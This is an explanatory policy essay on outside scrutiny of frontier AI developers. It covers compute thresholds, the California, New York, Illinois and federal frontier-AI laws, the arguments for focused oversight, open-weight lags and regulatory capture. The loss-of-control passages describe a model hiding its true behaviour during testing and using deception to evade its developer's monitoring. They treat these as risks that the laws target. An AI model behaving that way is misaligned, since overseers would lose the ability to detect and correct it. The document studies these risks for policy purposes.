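# Outside scrutiny of the private companies that hold frontier AI models

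## Frontier models, the companies that hold them and the risks at issue

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data that people can adapt to many tasks. The same model can draft contracts, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few private companies, the frontier developers, train and hold the most capable ones. Until recently, those companies alone decided how to test a new model, whom to tell about the results and when to release it. Governments now claim some part in these decisions. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier models in 2025 and 2026, and a federal bill is before the US Congress.

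"At or near the highest capability" is too vague for a statute, so legislators use a number instead. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. It becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same number and nearly the same wording, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* shows. The number is the total operations used in training, known as training compute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks for governing such models, mistakenly describes the unit as operations per second. A processor that performs a thousand trillion operations per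 second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, and a data centre running 100,000 of them at full speed would need about twelve days. The total includes any further training after the original run, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model.

Compute measures the effort put into a model, and only indirectly its capability. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute's findings, in which California's legislature acknowledged this limit by stating that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk.

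Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model weights. CSIS describes them as parameters that scale the signals between the neurons of a neural network and so determine, step by step, how an input becomes an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, which makes theft a serious matter. A company that runs a model on its own machines can refuse a request, record it or close an account, but those controls don't apply to a thief running a copy. Eight of the nine frameworks that CSIS compared include security measures. The exception, which surprised CSIS, is the proposal that the developer Anthropic wrote for legislators. Some developers deliberately let anyone download the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models.

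### From training to release

Training begins with weights set at random. A program feeds the model a fragment of text, compares its guess at what comes next with the real continuation, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. The developer then fine-tunes the model on smaller sets of chosen examples and adds reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, the developer has to find out after training what the model can do.

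The company then often uses the model itself before any customer does. Staff may use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. This is called internal deployment, and it is the only way a model is used if the company never releases it.

In the FRONTIER Act, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, unless the third party receives it mainly to develop or evaluate it. A model that only employees use is therefore not deployed under the bill, and neither is one lent to an outside tester. However, a large developer's safety framework, its published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, must cover how the company decides whether to use a model internally as well as whether to deploy it. A company becomes a "frontier developer" before either decision, once it has started training a model above the compute threshold.

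A company can release a model through an app or a programming interface, keeping the weights on its own servers and perhaps admitting only selected customers at first. It can also publish the weights, which it cannot then recall. Developers keep changing their models after release, so the product on sale may differ in important ways from the model an evaluator examined months earlier. Under the bill, a new fine-tuning option, a release of weights or an added feature counts as a "substantial modification" if it is significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

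### The companies, and what outsiders can see

The federal government's testing agreements give a fair idea of which companies hold frontier models. CSIS reports that by June 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the federal government, had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the large developers that must register with New York by 1 January 2027. However, a testing agreement does not prove that a company's models are among the most advanced, and the five companies do not include Meta or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which also train large models.

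Some outsiders can see more than others. Members of the public can try a released model and read its developer's safety framework and release report, but they learn only what the company chooses to announce about an unreleased model. New York's law, which applies from January 2027, will leave that mostly unchanged. Developers will have to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. When a large developer uses models internally, it must instead send the state quarterly summaries of its own catastrophic-risk assessments. The state receives the company's conclusions but no means of testing the model.

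CAISI has closer access, because its agreements let it examine models before release. But those agreements are voluntary, as is the broader scheme for early government access that a June 2026 executive order set up. None of these arrangements requires a company to tell the public which unreleased models it is running or what it uses them for.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Legislators have defined misuse more fully than the other risks. Someone who wants to spread a pathogen or shut down a power grid usually lacks the expertise, and a capable model could supply it. The definitions depend on how much the model adds. RAISE covers "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, while the FRONTIER Act covers assistance "that is not publicly available" and extends to cyber weapons. Both exclude risks from information that is already public. For cyberattacks,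 the capability is no longer hypothetical. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, this led the White House to consider government review of such models before release. Exploiting a vulnerability still takes further work after finding it, and defenders can use the same findings to make repairs.

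Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of its developer and its user. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scored well, which may not be what the developer wanted, and a model capable of planning might hide the difference during testing. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades control, as well as cyberattacks, theft or extortion that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The bill would also require developers to report, as a critical safety incident, a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, except in evaluations designed to provoke such deception. Much of the disagreement about loss of control concerns that exception, because people differ over how far a model's behavior under deliberate provocation predicts its behavior in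 ordinary work. A developer could lose control of a model it has not released, because a model used internally may already have access to the company's code and computers.

A model that does exactly what it is told could help the wrong person seize power. People trying to overthrow a government have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse. A model able to do that work would weaken this check, whether the person in command was a company executive, an official with privileged access or an intruder who had stolen the weights. This argument depends on a forecast that models will be able to replace such people in large numbers, so it currently has less support than the argument about cyberattacks. Seizure of power is also the risk that the law covers least. According to CSIS, the American bills cover weapons, serious crimes with minimal human control, cyberattacks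 and, in most of the bills, loss of control. The European Union adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. RAISE and the FRONTIER Act both exclude the federal government's lawful activity from catastrophic risk, so neither would cover a concentration of power that federal officials achieved by lawful steps.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage. Each law sets its own thresholds, which start lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. RAISE and the FRONTIER Act set them at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The federal bill does not count a fall in share prices as property damage, so a market panic over an AI failure would not qualify by itself. European law covers more kinds of harm, including disruption of infrastructure, violations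 of rights and damage to the environment.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction would kill more than 150 million times as many people as a catastrophe with 50 deaths, but the most important difference for policy is that humanity could not recover from an existential disaster and try again. After a smaller catastrophe, the survivors can investigate, compensate the victims and change the rules. Incident reports and fines are useful only if someone is left to learn from them.

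The two American definitions have no separate category for existential risk. An event that killed everyone would pass the 50-person threshold if it arose from one of the listed acts, but a slow loss of human influence with no single incident would not be covered. The FRONTIER Act also treats risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and magnitude of each. People can at least attempt this comparison for an accident with a hundred victims, but the loss from extinction is so large that the result depends almost entirely on its probability, which there is no agreed way to estimate.

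### Evaluation, audit, scrutiny and oversight

Evaluation and auditing examine different things, but people use the words loosely. California's legislators added a requirement to SB 53 and later removed it. CSIS describes this requirement as a duty to retain a third-party evaluator, but in the next sentence it uses the term "third-party auditing" for the optional version that survived.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, such as guide a novice through the production of a toxin, or what it tends to do, such as mislead its users. An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. If that standard is a weak safety framework that the company wrote for itself, the company can pass its audit while holding a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act is meant to address this problem by providing for two examinations. Large developers would hire a third party every year for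 a "compliance audit", which checks whether they follow their own published framework. The biggest would also undergo an "assessment" by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that the government licenses for this purpose, which would judge whether the framework and the company's handling of risk are adequate.

Scrutiny is any examination of a developer or its models by people outside the company. It includes outside audits, government tests and academics' experiments on public models. A developer's own evaluations, however careful, are not scrutiny. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind one of the state's two auditing laws, made this distinction when she told the public not to expect companies to "simply grade" their "own homework", CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports.

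Oversight is scrutiny combined with the power to require a change. If CAISI tests a model under a voluntary agreement and finds a serious danger, it can tell the company, but the company decides what to do about it, so the testing is only scrutiny. It would be oversight if the company then had to repair the model or hold it back.

### The laws and bills

The American state laws follow a failed Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have applied to computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and would have required a means of shutting a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, later introduced SB 53, a much lighter law based on disclosure. New York amended RAISE in March 2026 to bring it closer to the Californian text. Illinois then became the third state to legislate and the first to mandate independent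 audits, despite what Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls strong opposition by the Trump administration to state laws on AI developers. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect a year after California's, and the Illinois audits begin a year after that (DLA Piper, 2026).

SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. The table gives the date both laws take effect, since California statutes ordinarily do so on the 1 January after signing, but their main duties start later. Newsom has since ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

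The federal bill is the least settled item. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced it with Representative Lori Trahan, had hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version that would let more protective state laws survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet public. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

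| Law or bill | Place | Status in early December 2026 | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection) | California | Law; signed September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 813 (designation of IVOs) | California | Law; signed 9 September 2026 | 1 January 2027 by the state's ordinary rule |
| AB 1405 (register of AI auditors) | California | Law; signed 9 September 2026 | 1 January 2027 by the state's ordinary rule; registration compulsory from 2029 under the statute |
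| RAISE Act (safety frameworks, 72-hour incident reports) | New York | Law; signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (safety frameworks, annual independent audits) | Illinois | Law; signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| AI Act, with its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models | European Union | Law; Code published July 2025 | 1 August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 |
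| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (federal framework, audit and IVO rules) | United States | Bill; introduced 23 July 2026, under revision | Not in force |
| SB 1047 (safety duties and shutdown capability) | California | Vetoed September 2024 | Never in force |

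## The case for putting the heaviest oversight on a few developers

Several American laws put extra duties on the largest frontier developers and leave most other AI companies alone. The argument for singling these companies out has five premises:

1. New dangerous capabilities appear first in frontier models.
2. Few companies train such models, so outsiders can watch them at modest cost.
3. Competition gives these companies reasons to spend less on safety than the public would want.
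4. Outsiders cannot see a model that a company has not released.
5. Scrutiny can lead to a correction before the harm occurs.

If dangerous capabilities appear at the frontier and few companies work there, a regulator can focus on those companies. Competition and secrecy are reasons not to rely on the companies to oversee themselves. But oversight is wasted unless someone can correct a problem in time, and the assumption that someone can is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

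### From licensing to private certification

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) based the argument on three problems. A developer may fail to predict or notice a dangerous capability. Once a model is released, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse, because users keep finding ways around the safeguards. The capability can also spread, through theft, imitation or the publication of weights, to criminals and hostile governments whom no regulator can reach. Rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, govern known users and would miss much of this. They therefore proposed rules for development itself: safety standards, reports to a regulator, and enforcement that might go as far as licensing. They considered self-regulation an important first step but thought it would probably not be enough.

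The same year, in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023) treated governance as partly a problem of information. (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots.) They gave six requirements for effective outside scrutiny, under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. By a searching attitude they meant that outsiders should try to break a model in ways nobody has prescribed, since a company can prepare for a fixed test, as Volkswagen did when it designed cars to meet emissions limits only during regulators' tests. Proportionality means that the most capable and most novel models should get the most scrutiny, just as aviation regulators examine a new aircraft design more closely than a change to an old one.

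*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024, calls for mandatory risk assessments with enforceable consequences, including some that put the burden of proof on developers (passage reproduced in an online forum post, *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*). A company would have to show that its model was safe enough, whereas usually a regulator must show that a product is dangerous before restricting it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stressed that the paper calls for strict government regulation and not codes that industry writes for itself. He complained in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies do.

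Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, rejects a central government regulator but starts from nearly the same facts. He argues that new capabilities will most likely emerge first at the frontier, where a small number of firms work. He would have the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. In exchange, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that their customers cause by misusing the models. He would also regulate the company instead of the individual model, because developers change their models' weights almost weekly. California's scheme for designating IVOs similarly divides the work between the state and private examiners.

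People who disagree sharply about who should oversee AI developers therefore agree that oversight should focus on the few at the frontier. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the works are not independent. Ball cites *Frontier AI Regulation* for further reasons to focus on the frontier.

### Whether the premises hold

A model's general performance tends to improve smoothly with more compute and data, so the largest training runs usually reach a given level first. Particular abilities can appear abruptly, however. Anderljung and colleagues give modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi as examples, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. In 2023 they conceded that no deployed model yet seemed capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety. But Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports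 that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

Danger tends to start at the frontier, but not always. Researchers once set a narrow drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. No law on frontier models would cover such a system. An older model can also become more dangerous after release, when users fine-tune it, connect it to other software or find better ways to prompt it. And open-weight models sometimes lead. According to Zhang, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 had the best results of any model at searching and browsing when it came out in January 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has narrowed its scope to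 risks that arise at the frontier. Bengio's stated reason is that expert analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, but that isn't evidence that harm will begin there. The general tendency is a good reason to look at the frontier first, but not to look only there.

Ball argues that the government can monitor frontier development fairly easily, without a massive increase in state capacity, because so few firms are involved. This is plausible if the alternative is to police everyone who uses a model. But each firm is expensive to examine. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, says that the private sector holds nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Britain gave its first government testing body £100 million, which is small beside a national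 budget, but legislatures do not always fund what they support. Ball gives the example of the American bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has bipartisan backing but lacks the money and modern computer systems to do its job.

The premise about competition is an argument about incentives, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose an extra round of safety work would cost a developer $10 million, plus $100 million in sales lost to rivals during the delay, and would cut the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. On average, the work would prevent $500 million in damage. If lawsuits would make the company pay only a tenth of the damage, the work would save it an average of $50 million, less than half of its $110 million cost. A company that cares only about profit would skip the work, and one that did it anyway would lose sales to rivals that didn't.

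The historical evidence comes from other industries. In the ASPIRE paper, Anderljung and colleagues point to tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, and to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes they attribute partly to a certification rushed to match a competitor's delivery schedule. AI developers don't always behave this way. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos, and Zhang notes that nearly all the published safety frameworks set limits for weapons and cyber capabilities, though he adds that nobody knows whether such commitments would hold under pressure. Competition probably reduces spending on safety, but none of these sources measures by how much.

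Some outside testers see unreleased models, but only because the companies agree. They include CAISI and METR, a nonprofit evaluator to which OpenAI and Anthropic give early access. The ASPIRE paper describes control over access as a de facto veto over scrutiny, and Hatheway reports that organisations without a relationship with the developers often cannot get full access. The companies' control over access matters most during internal deployment, when a thief could already steal the weights.

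### Five links between a danger and its correction

Scrutiny can prevent harm only if the rules cover the company that has the dangerous model and evidence of the danger reaches somebody outside the company. That person must then read the evidence correctly, and somebody with the authority to act on it must do so before the harm occurs.

Outside scrutiny depends on several conditions, any of which can fail on its own. An American statute may be unenforceable in practice against a developer in China. A company that can forbid its examiners to speak can keep their findings from everyone who might use them. Evidence is also hard to interpret, especially when a test finds nothing. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Examiners may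 also have reasons to overlook problems. Enron's auditors failed to report its fraud partly because they were not independent of its managers and had incentives not to criticise them. Reviewers may lack authority, too. Under the White House plan that Hatheway criticised in May 2026, intelligence and cyber officials would have reviewed new models without necessarily being able to block a release. Reviewers can also run out of time when testing starts late or an agency has too few staff.

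Suppose, purely for illustration, that the five links are independent and that each holds 80% of the time. The chance that all of them hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If each of the five links works 80% of the time, the whole system would fail about two times in three. Perfecting one link would raise the overall success rate only to 41%. Raising all five to 90% would bring it to 59%, and reaching 80% overall would require each link to work about 96% of the time.

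Real links are not independent. An agency with skilled staff will probably both read evidence better and act on it sooner, which raises the chance that every link holds. That chance would be 80% if the links always held or failed together. It would be zero if no two ever failed on the same occasion, because with five links each failing a fifth of the time, one would fail every time. The 33% figure therefore illustrates how failures accumulate and is not an estimate of how well any actual law works.

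A second route to a correction helps less when it depends on the same agency as the first. Suppose that a government test and an employee's warning each have a 33% chance of leading to a correction. The chance that at least one succeeds is 55% if the two are wholly separate, but 49% if both go to the same agency, with the same authority and the same delays. Adding a third source of evidence that goes to that agency raises the chance to 57%. Keeping two sources, but raising the chance that the agency has enough authority and the chance that it acts in time from 80% to 95% each, brings it to 69%. On these assumptions, legislators who already have two good sources of evidence should next work on the agency's authority and speed.

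The multiplication leaves out two opposing effects. A company that expects an examination may fix problems beforehand, so scrutiny can prevent harm even when examiners find nothing. Poor scrutiny can also do damage by creating a false sense of security, as the ASPIRE paper warns. If a government believes its system works nine times out of ten when it actually works one time in three, it may allow releases it would otherwise have questioned.

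### Entrenchment and capture

Heavy rules might protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because compliance has fixed costs that weigh more on smaller rivals. A $10 million annual bill for audits and paperwork is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. If the smaller company gives up, the survivors face less competition and more of the economy depends on their models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares this dependence to the widespread reliance on a few processor designs, which allowed the Meltdown and Spectre flaws to create security risks on a huge scale.

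Critics also doubt the motives of companies that ask for regulation. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) note in *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* that some leading companies were calling for tighter rules. They see exaggeration in warnings about open models, and suggest that market leaders' economic interests may explain some of it. The contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though a note in the paper says that listing them does not imply their employers' endorsement.

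Legislators can answer much of the point about cost by exempting small companies, as several American laws do when they define "large" developers by revenue. The rival with $100 million then escapes the heaviest duties. A small company could still train a dangerous model, but the exemption shows that legislators can oversee a few developers heavily without doing the same to everyone who wants to compete with them. The suspicion about motives is a good reason to read a company's proposals with care, but it does not refute the argument, because a claim may be true even if it benefits the company making it.

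Exemptions do not address regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. Ball explains that this can happen without corruption, because a regulator finds it hard not to defer to companies that know far more than it does about a technical subject. Capture of this kind would be more likely to produce weak rules than oppressive ones, so it threatens the value of oversight as much as it threatens competitors.

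Ball worries more about other lobbies. Technology companies have rarely sought rules to keep rivals out, he says, but lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies all have something to lose from AI. They could all lobby a single regulator with power over general-purpose models, perhaps for a rule requiring licensed professionals to review any AI output that competes with their work. A narrow mandate would reduce this danger, because an agency that may act only on catastrophic risk has little to offer a lawyers' association. Ball's own remedy is competition among private examiners, but a developer that chooses and pays its examiner can press for friendly treatment. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, though they would have to withstand the same incentives that failed at Enron.

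### Open-weight models and the length of the warning

Oversight of a developer may achieve little if anyone can soon download a model as good as the developer's, and the shorter the delay, the less it achieves. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, and sometimes much sooner. Users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online within a week of its restricted release in February 2023. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT.

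The delay is now typically measured in months. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate on the same index was three months, so the lag has not been shrinking steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

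The true gap could be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference may be because outside hosts run the open models badly. If the same correction applied to Epoch's index, four months would become nearly eight. But for a particular danger, the gap could be much narrower than average. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's August 2025 testing, the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

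If outside testers take 30 days to find a dangerous capability and an agency takes another 30 to decide what to do, starting the tests on release day leaves the people who run power grids and hospitals 60 days to prepare before an open-weight equivalent arrives, four months (about 120 days) after release. Starting the tests two months before release gives them the full 120 days. Early access therefore doubles the warning in this example, even though the testers and the agency work no faster.

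The effect of a long delay before release depends on how open-weight developers catch up. The ASPIRE paper recommends at least six months of outside scrutiny for a frontier model, which is longer than Epoch's average lag. If open-weight developers would match the closed model four months after its planned release date whether or not it was released on time, their model would appear two months before a six-month review ended. If they catch up partly by training on the closed model's outputs, as the Stanford researchers did, the delay would hold them back as well. How much open-weight progress comes from such copying therefore matters to anyone setting the length of a review.

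The lag between closed and open-weight models mainly weakens oversight meant to keep a capability from spreading. Withholding a closed model cannot do that for long unless open-weight developers also withhold theirs. But a few months' notice can still be enough to repair software or secure a laboratory supply chain, and the lag is irrelevant to the risk that a model escapes its developer's control before anyone else has one like it.

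### What the dispute over open release needs from closed developers

The debate over whether developers should publish model weights is partly about how dangerous the closed models are. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue that some models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. Openness tends to help defenders in ordinary software, because they can find and repair flaws together, but Seger's group expects the balance to shift towards attackers as models improve. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for harmful purposes. Flaws in a model are also slow to study and hard to repair, and the developer cannot make users install the fix. The group recommends releasing models in stages or giving researchers controlled access, and accepts that open release may become safe later, as society grows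 more resilient.

Kapoor's group asks instead how much risk an open model adds to what already exists, which they call the marginal risk. To estimate it, an analyst has to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and the existing defences, find evidence of what the open model adds, consider how easily new defences could absorb it, and state the remaining assumptions. The group applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. They found considerable marginal risk from open image models that produce sexual pictures of real people without consent, but low marginal risk, as of early 2024, from using open models to find software vulnerabilities.

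The result can depend on the choice of comparison. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker succeeds 2% of the time with a web search, 5% with a closed model after evading its safeguards, and 6% with an open model. Publishing the open model's weights adds four percentage points compared with the web but only one compared with the closed model. If a regulator uses closed models as the baseline, that baseline also rises with every closed release. Ten successive open releases could each look minor because they added only one point, even though together the models had made attacks far more likely to succeed.

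Both groups therefore need reliable facts about closed models. Kapoor's group warns against assuming that a closed release is safe, because its safeguards may fail. The controlled access that Seger's group prefers is an improvement only if the controls work. Eiras and colleagues, who favour open release, likewise advise developers to compare an open model with its closest closed competitor. The companies hold the best evidence on how often users defeat their safeguards and what those users then obtain. Scrutiny of closed developers would give outsiders this evidence, which would be useful even to someone who wants every model to be open.

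### Malicious actors outside the rules

Eiras and colleagues doubt that regulating closed developers will stop people who intend harm. They argue that regulators concentrate on large companies, while criminals can build their own models and sell them through illicit channels. Legitimate users would then pay more and get less, and the criminals would carry on. They add that other safeguards provide much of the protection against misuse. A would-be poisoner still has to acquire chemicals and equipment, and internet providers, cloud companies and the police all have chances to intervene.

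This is a strong objection to any claim that overseeing a few companies is sufficient. Whether it also counts against having such oversight at all depends on what criminals can build without help. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 series of open models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, which a rich criminal group could afford. It could not easily afford the chips, staff and experiments behind a frontier model. The Stanford project cost only $600 because Meta had already paid to train the underlying model. Criminals who want the newest capabilities must steal them from a frontier developer, evade its safeguards, or wait for an open-weight equivalent. Oversight can make theft and evasion harder, but it can't remove the older models that are already available to download.

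Eiras and colleagues also based their judgement on what models could do in 2024, writing that catastrophic risks were not a substantial concern for existing models because their capabilities were limited. That claim is hard to make about today's models, given Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4.6 and its restriction of Mythos. The practical point Eiras and colleagues made about chemicals and equipment holds up better for biological and chemical weapons than for cyberattacks, which don't require goods that customs officers could seize.

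### Regulating uses and building resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a fuller alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and through ordinary institutions, and they want policy to aim at resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. The 2024 paper on marginal risk, which both men also worked on, shows what this means in practice. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Software companies can use the same tools as attackers to find and fix flaws first, and they have better access to their own systems. Such defences work against foreign, open and stolen models, none of which a domestic regulator can control.

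The related proposal to regulate how AI is used has a similar appeal, since fraud and hacking are already illegal. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) proposes punishing improper use, leaving open development unrestricted, and exempting developers from liability for misuse they did not encourage.

Ball, who opposes heavy regulation, explains why this is not enough. If AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police must respond to each one, while the developer that could have prevented them all at once has little duty to do so. When legislators try to prevent misuse in advance by regulating users, they impose paperwork on firms throughout the economy. The problem is worse for catastrophes, because punishing the culprit afterwards does not bring back the dead. When a model escapes control inside the company that trained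 it, there may be no customer or criminal user to regulate.

Resilience also takes time, and its success depends on the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity not changing dramatically as models improve, an assumption Kapoor's group stated in 2024. Zhang cites early polling in which experts increasingly expect the balance to favour attackers, at least for a while. An attacker needs only one flaw, and a hospital with old software may need months to fix it even after the manufacturer releases a patch.

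For these reasons, resilience works better alongside oversight than as a replacement for it. Defenders can prepare for a capability only if they know it is coming, and the earliest evidence is usually inside a frontier developer. People still disagree about how to divide money and attention between them. Most should go to defences throughout society if progress is as gradual as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but early access to the developers is much more valuable if dangerous capabilities can appear within a single generation of models.

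### Power over the developers

A government that can examine every frontier model might misuse what it learns. Its testers would discover which software flaws a new model can find, and its spies might want to exploit those flaws before anyone repaired them. Officials could also threaten a slow review to make a developer change how its model answers political questions. The White House plan of May 2026 gives some support to the worry about misuse, because one option would have put the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage, among the bodies overseeing the review. Ball doubts that any set of actors should have absolute control over the development of something so powerful, and he expects companies to withhold information from a regulator that might use it against them.

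Concentration of power is also one of the best reasons for oversight. Without oversight, a few executives decide which capabilities exist, who may use them and what their models will refuse to do. If one of them used an unreleased model to gain political power, nobody outside the company would be able to notice. Hatheway makes a milder version of this point about Mythos, arguing that the decision to withhold it may have been responsible, but that the public was relying on one company's discretion.

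In the longer of their two papers, Eiras and colleagues propose openness as the solution to both problems. They think it would preserve a balance of power even if AI came to match human abilities in general. Openness prevents a government or a company from being the only holder of a model, but it equalises power less than it seems to, because a model's usefulness depends on how many copies its owner can run. Kapoor and colleagues, who count the spread of decision-making among the benefits of open models, concede that such models are unlikely to make the market for computing hardware less concentrated. Openness also gives dangerous capabilities to people whom a balance of power does not deter, such as terrorists who expect to die.

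Dividing the work of oversight offers more protection. Some people can test models while others have the power to order changes, and those who give the orders can be required to publish their reasons and defend them in court. Ball's competing private bodies and the network of university and nonprofit institutes that Hatheway recommends would both keep any one agency from controlling the evidence. But every additional examiner could leak a model's secrets, and every additional step takes time. If a court needs five months to review an order to withhold a model, an average open-weight competitor will have caught up before the judgment. Letting the order take effect at once would avoid that delay, but an official acting in bad faith could then do damage for five months before the court ruled.

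## Deciding which developers are covered

A law that applies to only a few developers has to define which ones, preferably in a way that lets a company know before it starts training whether it is covered. Legislators can base the definition on training compute, a model's measured capability, the company's revenue or its spending on AI research. They can also let an agency designate models that don't meet the numerical criteria.

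### What each test measures

Training compute is the usual starting point because a company knows the figure early. A large training run can need tens of thousands of chips, so the developer has to plan it carefully. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a cloud provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. But compute doesn't measure much of what makes a model dangerous, such as training data about pathogens or access to other software.

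Capability is closer to what legislators worry about, though *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) still classes it as an imperfect proxy for risk. A company cannot test a model before training it, so it cannot use a capability test to find out beforehand which rules apply. A developer might also tune a model to score just below the limit on a known benchmark. Cutting training compute to stay under a compute limit is a greater sacrifice, because it usually makes the whole model worse.

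A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares small companies, but a developer may hold a dangerous model long before it sells anything. Spending on AI research tracks AI development more closely, although accountants have to decide what counts when the same chips train models and serve customers. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the largest online platforms. A user threshold for AI would miss every model used only inside the company that built it.

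Designation lets an agency cover a model that falls below every numerical threshold, provided the agency knows the model exists. CSIS reports that a draft of SB 53 contained a weak form of this power. California's attorney general would have alerted the legislature to dangerous smaller developers, but could not have covered them without a new law. Legislators later dropped this provision.

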